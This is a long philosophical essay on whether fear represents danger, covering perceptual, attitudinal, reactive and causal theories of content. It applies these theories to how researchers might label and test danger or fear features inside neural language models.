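The phrase "the danger way" needs explaining. Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, describe fear as an ongoing engagement with a thing so as to avoid it. The frightened person's attention stays on the predator, and her thinking goes into getting away from it. They do not define fear by any one piece of behaviour, since a frightened person may run, freeze or attack. They suggest that someone who attacks out of fear does so as a last resort, to avoid the threat, whereas hostility organises an angry person's behaviour from the start. An angry person may even act meekly to catch an enemy off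 guard later.

The analogy with belief shows that "is dangerous" does not belong in the third of Grzankowski's claims. This doesn't refute the perceptual theory, because perceptual theorists never put it there. They can still hold that fearing the dog consists in representing it as dangerous. Rossi and Tappolet (2019), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, likewise argue that Deonna and Teroni's main argument fails to show that formal objects are absent from the content of emotions.

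Rossi and Tappolet also raise a dilemma, which Grzankowski quotes, about what "correct" means on the attitudinal theory. If the walker's fear is correct when it corresponds to how things are with the dog, it looks as though the fear represents the dog as being some way, and the theory is likely to collapse into the perceptual one. If "correct" means that she has reason to be afraid, or ought to be, the theory no longer explains why the formal object should settle whether the fear is correct. This second option is awkward because a bribe can be a reason to fear a harmless teacup, so a bare appeal to reasons does not single out danger.

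Grzankowski thinks there is a position between the two. It is fitting to take an umbrella when it rains and to use a salad fork for salad, but taking an umbrella does not represent anything as prudent. Something can therefore be right or wrong for a situation without being accurate or inaccurate, so the step from "fear can be incorrect" to "fear represents danger" needs an argument. These examples do not explain what makes danger, rather than, say, furriness, the standard for fear.

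Deonna and Teroni argue that fear has danger as its standard partly because fear is sensitive to evidence of danger. They imagine a state that people rely on when deliberating, as they do with belief, but that simply happens to them and never changes in response to evidence. They see no hope of arguing that such a state would be correct if and only if its content were true. Real beliefs have truth as their standard because they do respond to evidence. Deonna and Teroni also accept that anger could not have offence as its formal object if it involved the same hostile behaviour but arose from strategic calculation in some cultures and moral disapproval in others, with offence only an occasional trigger.

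This may seem to confuse a justified fear with a correct one. The walker whose neighbour lies to her about the spaniel is responding to her evidence, but her fear is still incorrect. Deonna and Teroni reply that responsiveness to evidence explains why danger is the relevant standard but does not define correctness, and that whether the walker's fear meets the standard depends on whether the dog is dangerous. Their reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because belief works the same way.

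But fear cannot be sensitive to evidence that a dog is dangerous unless the frightened person somehow registers that evidence, and Deonna and Teroni concede that this means representing the value, here the danger, before the emotion. They think the concession is harmless, because it leaves open how the earlier representation works, and their theory is about what makes the *fear* an evaluation. On the model they find most economical, a walker only has to notice the dog's bared teeth, its speed and the gap in the hedge, which in these circumstances amount to danger. She does not have to apply a concept to these features or detect a look that all dangerous things share. They say the difficulty is explaining why her fear counts as a reaction to the danger when she has noticed only these features. They suggest it may be enough that she would be afraid if the danger were there and would not be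 if it were absent.

### Sharp teeth or danger

If fear needs an earlier grasp of danger, it may be better to say so outright, as reactive theorists do. Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Massin all hold that emotions are responses to real or apparent value that a person has already grasped. They agree with the attitudinal theorists that fear itself does not represent the dog as dangerous, but they add that every fear depends on some other state that does, such as a perception, belief, memory or imagining. That state can occur without fear. For example, a vet may see that a dog is dangerous and feel nothing in particular about it.

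Massin's argument for this view concerns the reasons for which people fear things. Someone who is afraid of a tiger can say that he fears it because it is dangerous. On the perceptual theory this cannot be his reason, because his fear *is* his experience of the tiger as dangerous, and nothing is a reason for itself. Tappolet accordingly says that a dog's sharp teeth and short temper are what give a person reason to see it as fearsome. Deonna and Teroni give a similar answer. Massin rejects this answer on two grounds.

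One argument for treating danger itself as the reason for fear is that almost nobody knows all the facts that make an animal dangerous. A lion with sharp teeth is dangerous only if it is also untamed, close enough to reach the person, not behind bars, and not about to die of a heart attack. If the reason for fearing it were all such facts together, few people would ever be justified in fearing a lion, though anybody can notice that it is dangerous. But this argument seems to require too much of a reason. A wet pavement is a reason to believe that it has rained, even for someone who has not ruled out a street-cleaning lorry.

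Massin's other argument is better. If the walker says, "I'm afraid of that dog because it has sharp teeth and is running at me, which doesn't make it dangerous in the least," the second half of her sentence undermines the explanation in the first. He concludes that the teeth seemed to justify her fear only because we took them to imply danger, and that the danger itself justified it. By contrast, she can sensibly say, "I'm afraid of it because it's dangerous, but not because of its teeth."

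Díaz and Tappolet reply that the fact that a tiger is about to attack you can be sufficient reason to fear it. They take their corpus and survey data to suggest that ordinary speakers recognise reasons for fear that are not about danger as such. They also examined Müller's related linguistic argument that we speak of emotions, but not perceptions, as "directed towards" or "aimed at" things. In a corpus of more than a billion words of American English, they found no instances of "fear directed towards", "fear aimed at" or "fear directed at". People say that they are afraid *of* the dog, and this "of" no more suggests aiming than the "of" in "a view of the landscape".

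The walker's reason for being afraid may be that the dog is baring its teeth, and this may be a reason because it makes the dog dangerous. Denying the danger would then be odd because she would be taking back what made her reason a good one. The perceptual theorist can also explain the oddness, because on that theory she would be denying that things are as her fear represents them. So the oddness shows that danger matters to the justification of fear, but not that she had to grasp the danger before she was afraid.

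Müller also objects that we can ask for what reason someone is afraid, but it makes little sense to ask for what reason someone sees a tree. Milona defends the perceptual theory by replying that, strictly speaking, nobody has a reason for an emotion. According to Milona, we talk as if people did because emotions depend heavily on beliefs and choices, which do have reasons. Milona admits that this reply may count against the theory, since it makes a very common way of talking untrue, but doesn't think this is a serious problem.

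The main problem for the reactive theory is the grasp of danger that is supposed to come before fear. Mulligan takes it to be a feeling of value. Díaz and Tappolet report the standard complaint that this feeling is either the emotion itself, and so does not precede it, or a mysterious state that we have no other reason to believe in. Massin's list of perceptions, beliefs, memories and imaginings is less mysterious, because nobody doubts that people have beliefs about danger. But a theory of fear must also cover sudden cases, such as the walker's first second in the lane, where a separate, unemotional grasp of danger is less plausible. Massin acknowledges that non-emotional grasps of value strike many philosophers as weird and does not try to remove the difficulty.

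### Doing without representation

In a doctoral dissertation at Lund University (2025), Pál-Wallin goes further and denies that emotions represent anything. Pál-Wallin starts from a point nearly everyone accepts, that emotions depend on other mental states. Nobody can be afraid of a bear without seeing, remembering, imagining or otherwise thinking of it. Those states already represent the bear, and they can also represent it as dangerous, since people often believe or imagine that things are dangerous. If an emotion is a response to a state with that content, there is no need to suppose that the emotion has the same content.

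Pál-Wallin suggests, more tentatively, that fear may be about the bear only because the states it depends on are about the bear. Pál-Wallin also questions whether an emotion's fittingness could consist only in its accuracy. Even if fear had a component that accurately represented danger, it would not follow that the whole emotion fitted its object, because the emotion includes much else.

The argument from duplication works against someone whose only reason for positing a content in fear is to explain how danger is involved in it. It doesn't rule out a second representation of danger, because a system can hold the same information in two places and use it differently in each. A perceptual theorist could say that the walker both believes the dog is dangerous and experiences it as dangerous, just as someone can know that a stove is hot and also feel the heat. Whether she has this second representation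 depends on how she works, and we need to know what would count as evidence for it.

### What a content has to explain

Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones propose in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that we should say a state represents something only if saying so adds something to the explanation of what the creature does. Their main example is a kind of bacterium that contains magnetosomes, small structures sensitive to magnetic fields. In the bacterium's home waters, the magnetosomes line up with the earth's magnetic field and turn it downwards, and its flagella then drive it into deep, oxygen-poor water, where it can survive. Natural selection favoured this arrangement, and the alignment is a reliable sign of where the oxygen-poor water lies.

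A biologist can explain every movement the bacterium makes by describing how the magnetic field turns the magnetosomes, how they turn the bacterium and how the flagella push it along. Saying that the magnetosomes also represent the direction of the oxygen-poor water adds nothing to this explanation. Schroeter and colleagues support this by noting that the explanation is the same whether we say the magnetosomes represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety.

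To pass the test, defenders of the view that fear represents danger would have to show three things. First, some internal structure carries that content and combines with a representation of the dog. Second, the structure has accuracy conditions that do not depend on someone choosing to read it a certain way. A red flag on a beach means danger only because people use it that way, and the same is true of a researcher's label on a feature until we find something more. Third, the content is danger in particular, rather than a simpler property that dangerous things often have.

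A child who prefers ice cream to broccoli illustrates this third requirement. Evolution may have given children a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were usually nourishing, but the child tastes sweetness, not nutrients. If she tasted nutrients, we would expect her to turn down artificially sweetened food, and she doesn't. Likewise, a creature that flees from everything large and fast may be responding only to size and speed, even if fleeing benefits it by keeping it away from predators.

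It is possible to pass this test. Schroeter and colleagues describe the philosopher Tyler Burge's contrast between smell and sight. An animal can find food by moving towards wherever the smell is stronger, and we can explain this without supposing that its nose supplies a model of the food. But when a round plate seen at an angle casts an oval image on the retina, the visual system uses such images to build a stable representation of something round. Because it separates the plate's shape from the changing pattern of light, it can get the shape wrong, and scientists use this possibility in their explanations.

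Does anything in an emotion keep track of danger in this way while the sights and sounds vary? Many psychologists explain emotions by appraisals, which are quick evaluations of how a situation bears on one's interests. Schroeter and colleagues doubt that appraisals do more than register incoming information as it changes. They also deny that an emotion must represent danger just because it is fitting when there is danger. Salivation is fitting when there is food in the mouth, since that is what it evolved to deal with, but it does not represent food. They conclude that the claim that emotions represent values is hard to defend and that nobody has yet defended it adequately, but they do not conclude that it is false.

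The salivation example matters for networks because it separates the question of whether there is a standard by which a state can be wrong from the question of whether the state represents the property in that standard. A feature could have danger as its formal object and still, like salivation, not represent that property.

### Grzankowski's test

Grzankowski agrees that the existing arguments have reached a stalemate, but thinks experiments could break it. If danger is a represented property, then something in the mind stands in for it, and we can look for that stand-in.

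He explains what a stand-in is by comparing a watch with an ant. One gear in a watch moves the minute hand. The gear's position varies with the hand's, a watchmaker designed it to do so, and it can come loose and spin uselessly, but it still seems wrong to say that the gear represents where the hand is. The foraging desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* keeps a running total of its distance and direction from its nest, a tiny hole in the desert floor, and heads almost straight home once it has found food. If an experimenter moves it, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, and finds no nest there. It then searches in widening loops, stopping at the nest but not at a white pebble or a leaf.

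The nest cannot set off the search, because the nest isn't there. Grzankowski finds it attractive to suppose that the ant has a placeholder for "home", that it compares where it has arrived with this placeholder, and that the result starts the search and eventually ends it. Unlike the gear, the placeholder is available when the thing it stands for is absent and can be used by other processes in the ant.

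On the content view of fear, the mind has a stand-in for danger that different processes can draw on, even when no particular sight or sound is present. On the attitude view, the mind represents the dog, its teeth and its position, and fear is an operation it performs on those representations. The difference is like that between a number in a computer's memory, which any later step of a program can fetch, and the step of adding two numbers, which acts on the data but is not itself stored for later use. Grzankowski does not predict whether psychologists will find such stand-ins. Good evidence of them would be a major advance for the content view, but if psychologists looked hard and found none, we would have strong reason to prefer the attitude view.

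The perceptual and reactive theories both posit a representation of danger, but they disagree about whether it is part of the fear or comes before it. The test does not decide between them, so a psychologist would also have to find out how the representation is related to the fear.

### What each theory predicts inside a network

None of these philosophers applies the dispute to neural networks, so the predictions in the table extend their views. The predictions depend on the large assumption that we have already found a state in the network that deserves the name "fear". Given such a state, each theory implies something about where the network would register danger and what would happen if a researcher interfered with it.

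| Theory | Where the network registers danger | What an intervention should show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | In the fear state itself | Removing the danger component destroys the fear, and no earlier danger feature is necessary |
| Attitudinal | Not in the fear, and perhaps nowhere as a single feature | Fear depends on teeth, speed and distance, and changes how later layers use them |
| Reactive | In a separate feature upstream of fear | Removing the earlier feature prevents fear, but the feature can be active without it |

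The perceptual theory's prediction depends on which version of the theory is used. On the parthood version, fear would contain a danger representation along with other things, such as a push towards avoidance. On the identity version, nothing of the fear would remain without the danger representation.

Comparing directions is not enough to show that a representation of fear contains one of danger. Take the fear direction from the two-unit example, **u** = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that a researcher has separately found a direction for danger, (1, 0). The fear direction is then 0.6 times the danger direction plus a remainder of (0, 0.8). But we can split **u** in this way along any direction that is not at right angles to it, including one for sentences about the seaside. The split would support the perceptual theory only if later layers used the danger component as information about danger.

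According to the reactive theory, fear depends on a prior representation of danger. Suppose that a feature in an early layer is active for savage dogs, thin ice and gas leaks alike, and that a fear feature follows in a later layer. If a researcher erases the early feature but leaves the information about teeth and ice intact, the reactive theorist should expect the fear feature to become inactive. If it stays active, the fear does not depend on a prior representation of danger, or at least not on that one. The attitudinal theorist can easily accept this second result, and so can a perceptual theorist who thinks that fear is the first state to represent danger.

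The attitudinal prediction is the hardest to check, partly because it predicts an absence, and failing to find a danger feature might only mean that the researcher used the wrong method. Finding a fear direction that changes the network's output does not count against the theory either, since a general readiness to avoid things could itself be a direction in activation space. When a researcher adds the fear direction to the sentence about the dog by the stove and the model writes about fleeing, the added vector may supply the information that the dog is dangerous, or it may change what the model does with information it already has. Grzankowski's contrast between a stored item and an operation is less sharp here than in a computer program, because later layers can in principle read any activation.

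His requirement that the stand-in work in the thing's absence also needs adapting for a language model, which receives only words about a dog, never the dog itself. The relevant absence is therefore of the words that describe the danger. Suppose a story begins with the dog baring its teeth in the lane, then moves on to supper and the next morning, when the walker's son asks which way he should go to school. If the model continues with a warning to avoid the lane, something from the start of the story has affected the answer. It could be a stored estimate of the lane's danger, or equally the sentence about the teeth, since the model's later layers can draw on its activations for earlier words and might work out the danger afresh.

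A researcher could try to tell these apart by changing the supposed danger feature to its value for a safe lane while leaving the information about the teeth unchanged. If the model then sends the boy down the lane and also stops advising the walker to warn her neighbours, both continuations relied on that feature. If each continuation instead draws directly on the information about the teeth, and no shared feature affects both, the content view loses its best evidence.

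An experiment like this may not address the philosophers' dispute. Deonna and Teroni say that their theory concerns evaluations made by a whole person, and that it is unclear whether their disagreement with the perceptual theorists can arise for processes below that level. Grzankowski thinks the methods of cognitive science can bear on the dispute, because both sides agree about how fear feels and when it is reasonable, but disagree about whether representation explains these facts. The experiment can show at most how danger figures in the network's processing. It cannot settle whether the state that uses this information is a way of fearing anything, because that depends on more than where the danger feature lies.

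## Typical causes as what fixes a formal object

The walker's fear was mistaken if the dog was harmless, so something must tie her fear to danger rather than to barking or dogs. An obvious candidate is what usually causes fear. On the simplest view, danger is the formal object of fear just because people are mostly afraid when something dangerous is around. This view is also easy to apply to neural networks, because researchers can record what activates a feature on millions of texts without first deciding whether the network has beliefs. The weakest form of the view relies only on correlation, and stronger forms also consider how the state came about or what people learn to do when they are in it.

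### Signs and mistakes

Smoke is a sign of fire because fires reliably produce it. In 1977 Dennis Stampe suggested that thoughts also get their objects from their causes. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern theories from Stampe's paper to Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which drew on the mathematical theory of information. In Dretske's sense, a state carries information about whatever it reliably occurs with, usually because that thing causes it. A pattern of neural activity that reliably occurs when a dog is in view carries information about dogs.

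Jerry Fodor called the simplest version the "crude causal theory". It holds that a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. According to *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, the theory runs into trouble because some cats fail to cause the symbol for cats and some things that are not cats do cause it. The second problem is harder. Suppose someone glimpses a fox at dusk and thinks "dog". We would want to call this a mistake, but foxes at dusk are among the things that cause her dog symbol, so on the crude theory the symbol stands for dogs or foxes at dusk, and she was right. The same reasoning applies to every other error, so nobody would ever make one. In 1984 Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because we can always extend the content with another "or".

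The problem arises for emotions too. Prinz points out in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that if fear represented whatever causes it, nobody's fear would ever be inaccurate. Likewise, where lava and dry ice also produce smoke, smoke is a sign of fire, lava or dry ice, so the smoke over a lava flow is not inaccurate.

### Naming a feature from the texts that activate it

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, as in the autoencoder example. Some have a language model write the label, then check how well the label predicts the feature's strength on new passages. This is a good test of a claim about correlation, but it tests a claim about the feature's formal object only if what usually activates a feature also determines when its activation is correct.

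Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages. In 900, someone describes a danger in alarming words, such as "Run, the dam is about to burst!" Another 60 contain alarming words but no danger, as when a friend shrieks in terror at the price of some curtains. The remaining 40 describe a danger calmly, as when an inspector notes that the crack in the dam has widened by four centimetres since Friday.

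A researcher who labels the feature "danger" is right about 940 of the passages, or 94 per cent. A colleague who prefers "alarming words" is right about 960, or 96 per cent. Someone who proposes "danger or alarming words" is right about all of them. If the best label is the one that fits the largest share of the activations, the last proposal wins, and under it the feature never makes a mistake. This does not depend on the numbers. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, write B for the occurrence of the state and X and Y for things that might cause it. Whenever X is true, "X or Y" is true as well, so

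Pr(X or Y | B) ≥ Pr(X | B),

where Pr(X | B) is the probability of X given B. A theory that picks the content by how probable it is, given the state, can therefore never prefer "dog" to "dog or fox".

Reading more passages would not help. If the researcher collects ten times as many in the same mix, she will have 9,000, 600 and 400, the same percentages as before. If the feature's formal object is danger, it is wrong to activate on the shrieks about the curtains and right to activate on the inspector's notes. If its formal object is alarming language, the reverse is true. The counts are the same either way, because they measure when the feature was active, not whether it should have been. The standard that makes some activations wrong has to come from something other than the counts. A kitchen smoke alarm that goes off for toast far more often than for fires is still a fire alarm, and the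 toast is a false alarm, because its makers designed it to detect fires.

Reading only the passages that activate the feature most strongly makes it harder to choose between the labels. If activation is highest where danger and alarming words occur together, the top twenty passages will all come from the 900, and every label will fit all twenty.

The counts so far also leave out the passages on which the feature was inactive. Suppose the whole collection contains 1,000 passages that describe danger in alarming words, 600 with alarming words but no danger, 400 that describe danger calmly, and many with neither danger nor alarming words, on which the feature is never active. We can then calculate how often the feature is active when each label applies.

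| Label | Activations that count as mistakes | Passages fitting the label on which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Danger or alarming words | 0 | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Alarming words | 40 | 960 of 1,600 (60%) |
| Danger | 60 | 940 of 1,400 (67%) |
| Danger in alarming words | 100 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The catch-all label now ranks last, which is an improvement. But "danger in alarming words" ranks first, and under that label the inspector's note about the dam counts as a mistake, which is not what people mean when they call the feature "danger".

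Roche and Sober found a more general obstacle. They examined eight basic theories on which a state's content depends only on probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of the theories can assign a state the content X rather than "X or Y", and some can assign it a distant cause, such as a dog, rather than a nearer one, such as the pattern the dog produces on the retina, but none can do both.

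The measure in the table favours near causes, and we can see why from the arithmetic. A danger can affect a language model only through words. Let W mean that a passage contains wording, alarming or calm, of a kind that tends to activate the feature, and suppose that danger makes a difference to the feature only by way of W. Then

Pr(B | danger) = Pr(W | danger) × Pr(B | W) + Pr(not W | danger) × Pr(B | not W).

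This is a weighted average of Pr(B | W) and Pr(B | not W). Since W makes activation more likely, Pr(B | W) is the larger, and the average cannot exceed it. So the wording will always score at least as high on this measure as the danger. By the same argument, the pattern of activity in the layer just before the feature will score at least as high as the wording. If we kept applying this measure, we would conclude that the feature is about the inside of the network.

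### Repairs to the input-based account

Stampe's own solution was to count only what happens in normal conditions. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, provided no season was so bad that it failed to grow. Similarly, foxes seen at dusk don't count toward the content of "dog", because dusk is a bad time to look at animals.

In the invented example, normal conditions might be complete, correctly spelled and literal passages. Requiring literal passages would exclude the shriek about the curtains. But the researcher's only reason to exclude exaggeration is that exaggerated words are a poor guide to danger, which assumes the answer she is looking for. Her colleague, who thinks the feature answers to alarming words, could just as well exclude the inspector's note as an abnormally flat way to describe a failing dam. Excluding misspelled passages would favor neither view,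 but it would probably leave the mix of passages as it was. Fodor raised a related objection. Even if we grant that a symbol means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means "dog" at dusk as well, rather than "dog or fox".

The researcher could learn more by writing the passages herself, describing the same dam once calmly and once in alarm, and the same curtains both ways. Suppose the feature is active on 190 of 200 passages with alarming words and no danger, but on only 10 of 200 that describe danger calmly. She would then know that the feature responds mainly to alarming words, and that "danger" scored 94 per cent because people usually describe dangers in such words. This test takes little effort, and anyone who names a feature ought to run it. But it only shows what activates the feature. The 190 passages could be successes for a good detector of alarming words or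 false alarms from a bad detector of danger.

It seems that a detector could be this often wrong about danger and still be a detector of danger, though a defender might deny it. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, in which case our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have difficulty allowing for this, and that this counts heavily against them. Similarly, a person with a severe phobia might be afraid mostly of harmless things, and we would still say that those fears were mistaken.

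Fodor's own proposal, first published in 1987, is that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones. Foxes cause the dog symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and required it to hold at the present moment, whatever the history, because a purely historical dependence does not make something a mistake. A bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate only because food had done so first, but their salivation at the bell is not a false thought about food.

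To apply this to the feature, a researcher would have to alter the network. She would look for a change that stops descriptions of danger from activating the feature, and check whether shrieks about curtains still activate it. Then she would look for a change that stops the shrieks from activating it, and check whether the inspector's note still does. If the shrieks' effect on the feature depended on the effect of the danger descriptions, but not the reverse, the 60 passages would count as false alarms whatever anyone had labelled them. No other repair to the input-based account offers as much.

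The result is unlikely to be so clear. The encyclopedia entry on causal theories describes a corresponding difficulty for the dog symbol. Dogs cause the symbol through many different sights and sounds, and someone could lose any one of these connections while keeping the rest, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend. Alarming words and calm reports could be separate routes of this kind, in which case Fodor's conditions would give the feature no content.

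Adams and Aizawa object that a drug or a well-placed electrode could produce the brain's dog symbol even if dogs did not, and so without depending on the supposedly fundamental connection between dogs and the symbol. Steering can activate a feature in the same way, and it would work just as well if descriptions of danger had no effect on the feature. Several critics also suspect that the theory assumes what it should explain, since the natural explanation for why foxes' effect on the dog symbol depends on dogs' effect is that the symbol already means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs.

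### Set up to be set off

Prinz looks for the standard in a state's history. Following Dretske, Prinz holds that a mental representation is a state that something reliably causes and that learning or evolution has "set up to be set off" by that thing, so as to detect it. A person acquires the concept of a dog by meeting dogs. Wolves and foxes will later activate the concept, but they played no part in forming it, so those activations are mistakes. Prinz calls what first set up a concept its "incipient cause" (reported in Artiga 2012).

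Prinz agrees with James that fear is a perception of changes in the body. When a person sees something dangerous, her heart races, and fear is a further state that registers the racing heart. "Registers" here means only that the bodily change reliably causes the state. Prinz denies that fear represents the bodily change, because knowing that one's blood vessels had narrowed would be of little use, and a racing heart, unlike danger, is no reason to run away. He concludes that fear has the function of detecting danger, and does so by registering the body. Similarly, a dog concept represents animals with a certain genome, although people who have never heard of genomes recognise dogs by their fur and barking. Prinz calls the fur and the racing heart "nominal contents" and the genome and the danger "real contents".

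Fear therefore represents its formal object. Prinz, however, defines the formal object as the property that makes an event elicit an emotion, which makes it a kind of cause. It can serve as a standard of correctness only because of the emotion's history. For example, the formal object of sadness is loss, but drink, music or pulling a sad face can sadden someone who has lost nothing. These cases count as errors because sadness was set up to detect loss. Prinz's treatment of particular objects is less convincing. He thinks sadness is about a death simply because the death caused it, but a film caused the girl at the party to fear the clown, and she was not afraid of the film. Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, accepts much of Prinz's account of how emotions attach to other mental states but rejects this part.

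Prinz's account of representation does not require a racing heart, so it can be applied to a language model. On this account, we could say that the feature registers mostly alarming words but represents danger, and that its activations on shrieks about curtains are mistakes. This is an attractive description of the 1,000 passages, but to justify it we would have to show that danger is what set the feature up. If the training text had the same mix as the collection, nine in ten of the passages that could have formed the feature contained both danger and alarming words, so the training history is as ambiguous as the sample about which of the two the feature represents.

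Prinz discusses the same difficulty in frogs. A frog has a detector that responds to flies and also to BB pellets. History rules out pellets, because the frog's ancestors never met any, but it doesn't rule out small, dark, airborne objects, since every fly they met was one. Prinz then looks at what the frog does when the detector goes off. The frog shoots out its tongue and eats, which makes sense for flies but not for dark specks in general. This is a sensible way to decide, but it no longer relies on what sets the detector off.

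Pineda, in *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?*, presses this point against the whole account. Evolution preserves traits for their effects and not for their causes, so it could not have favoured fear for being an effect of danger. It could have favoured fear for doing something useful when there was danger. But on Prinz's theory the bodily changes that help people run come before the fear and cause it, so it is hard to say what useful thing is left for the fear to do. (For a learned feature, the corresponding effects would be on the network's output, and whether training kept the feature for them is a further question.)

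Others doubt that a history of this kind is enough for representation. Herzberg, drawing on Burge, suggests that emotional feelings may carry information without being accurate or inaccurate, like the smell that guides an animal to food. A useful detector can also be inaccurate, since an animal may do best with one that gives many false alarms about predators.

In *Truly Enactive Emotion*, Hutto agrees with Prinz that evolution directs emotions at things that matter to us, but denies that this gives them content. He thinks a state can have the function of guiding a creature's responses to danger without the function of representing that there is danger. This objection is a bigger problem for Prinz's theory than for the claim that fear has a formal object, because attitudinal theorists already hold that danger can be the standard for fear without being part of its content.

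### Scenes and responses

De Sousa's account in *The Rationality of Emotion* also relies on history, in this case the person's own. People learn their emotions from what de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, which come first from early childhood and later from stories and art. These scenarios fix the formal object of each emotion. Each one pairs a type of situation, including its characteristic kind of object, with a set of normal responses. Which responses count as normal depends at first on biology and soon on culture. For example, a small child instinctively shrinks from a snarling dog, and her father pulls her back, holds her and says, "That was frightening, wasn't it?" She learns the name of her feeling from this scene, and later situations frighten her when they seem similar to it.

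Since the scene sets the standard, a later fear can fail to meet it, such as fear of a spaniel that resembles the snarling dog only in being a dog. The situation alone would leave the standard unclear, because the dog in the scene was loud, close and brown as well as dangerous, but the response helps to narrow it down. The child's father pulled her away and held her, which is a good way to deal with danger. If the trouble had been the noise, he would have covered her ears. Biologists and philosophers use responses in a similar way to interpret the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. According to *Teleosemantics*, these responses determine that the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake.

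A child can also learn the wrong lesson from a scene. If she learns fear by watching her father scream at house spiders and hide from them, a spider takes the dog's place in the scene. If appearing in the scene is enough to make something a proper object of fear, her fear of house spiders is correct. De Sousa's account can avoid this result by relying on the response again. Hiding is a way to deal with danger even when the thing one hides from is harmless, so she could learn from the scene that fear is correct when its object is dangerous, even though the spider is a bad example of a dangerous thing.

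A language model's training text contains both the situation and the response in such scenes, since a story about a snarling dog will often go on to describe somebody running away. But the model receives both as text, so the running can activate a feature just as the snarling can. The counterpart of the child's shrinking back is whatever the later layers do when the feature is active, and a list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly doesn't show this. The 1,000 passages would be the same whether the feature's activity led the model to write warnings and escapes or only to add exclamation marks.

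## Causal role as what fixes a formal object

According to the causal-role proposal, a feature has danger as its formal object if its activation makes the network treat whatever the text is about at that point, such as a dog, a lane or a dose of medicine, as dangerous. An activation is correct if that thing is dangerous and incorrect if it isn't. A stronger version adds that a feature can't have danger as its formal object in any other way. In both versions the activation must cause the treatment, so if a researcher lowers the feature's strength and changes nothing else, the network should stop treating the thing as dangerous, or do so less.

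### Treating a thing as dangerous

A father writes to a chatbot, "The farm dog is loose in the lane again. I'm about to walk my daughter to school. Can she take her scooter?" If the feature is inactive, the model might talk only about the scooter. If the proposal is right, activating the feature should make the model warn him about the dog, even though he didn't ask about it, and ask whether it has ever bitten anyone. The model should also suggest taking the road instead of the lane and, when comparing the two routes, give more weight to the harm the dog might do.

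For example, suppose the lane saves ten minutes, and the model estimates a 2 per cent chance of a bite and treats a bite as equivalent to losing 300 minutes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 300 = 6 minutes, so the model recommends the lane. If the feature doubles the weight on harm, the expected loss rises to 12 minutes and the model recommends the road. Raising the estimated chance of a bite to 4 per cent would lead to the same recommendation, so the recommendation alone can't show which change the feature made. Asking the model how likely a bite is might help distinguish them. A higher estimate would fit the view that the state represents danger, while a heavier weight on harm would fit the view that fear is a way of handling information the network already has.

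None of these effects is enough alone. A disgust feature would also steer people away from mouldy bread, a curiosity feature would also produce questions, and a fussy style adds warnings to everything. The effects have to occur together and concern the same thing. This requirement also helps with a question the autoencoder example left open, which is what would make a fear a fear *of* the dog. If the model's warnings and detours concern the dog and not the scooter, the dog is the particular object on this occasion.

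The effects also depend on what the network is doing. A model that can run commands on a computer might ask for confirmation before deleting a folder, or copy it first. Someone who wants to know where to run with the bulls is looking for danger, so a sensible answer won't simply steer them away from it. The list of effects is therefore open-ended, and includes whatever would make sense, given the network's task, if the thing were likely to do harm.

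### From the role of fear to its standard

The proposal draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, traces the view to Hilary Putnam, David Armstrong and David Lewis, among others. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes one way to apply it to fear, on which someone fears a thing when a representation of it as dangerous plays the right role in their mental life.

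Role theories of meaning treat content in a similar way. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Ned Block gives the example of a symbol in a person's internal code that joins FELIX IS A CAT to FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The symbol means "if … then" when, among other things, a person who has the whole formula and FELIX IS A CAT tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. Block counts only some of a symbol's effects, just as a description of herring's culinary role leaves out the fact that herring may occasionally amuse penguins. For a network feature, we would similarly count only its effects on what the network concludes, recommends and does, and leave out the heat it adds to a chip.

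In Gilbert Harman's version of conceptual role semantics, excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, the content of thoughts, including fears, depends on their role, which includes their part in reasoning that leads to action. Harman assigns roles to concepts because most whole thoughts occur once or never. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, for example, has a content but no regular use. Features suit this kind of theory fairly well because, like concepts, they recur in many contexts.

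With these sources, the argument for the proposal goes roughly as follows:

1. A feature's formal object is the property a thing must have for the feature's activation to be correct about it.
2. Which property this is depends on what kind of attitude the activation is, or on its content.
3. Both the kind of attitude and the content depend on causal role.
4. A causal role includes effects as well as causes.
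5. The effects that tie a state to danger are those that amount to treating a thing as dangerous.
6. So a feature whose activation makes the network treat things as dangerous has danger as its formal object.

The first premise is a definition. The second is compatible with both sides of the earlier dispute about representation. Deonna and Teroni's *Emotions as Attitudes* traces fear's link with danger to the attitude, while perceptual theorists trace it to the content. The proposal doesn't have to choose between them, because its third premise covers both attitudes and contents.

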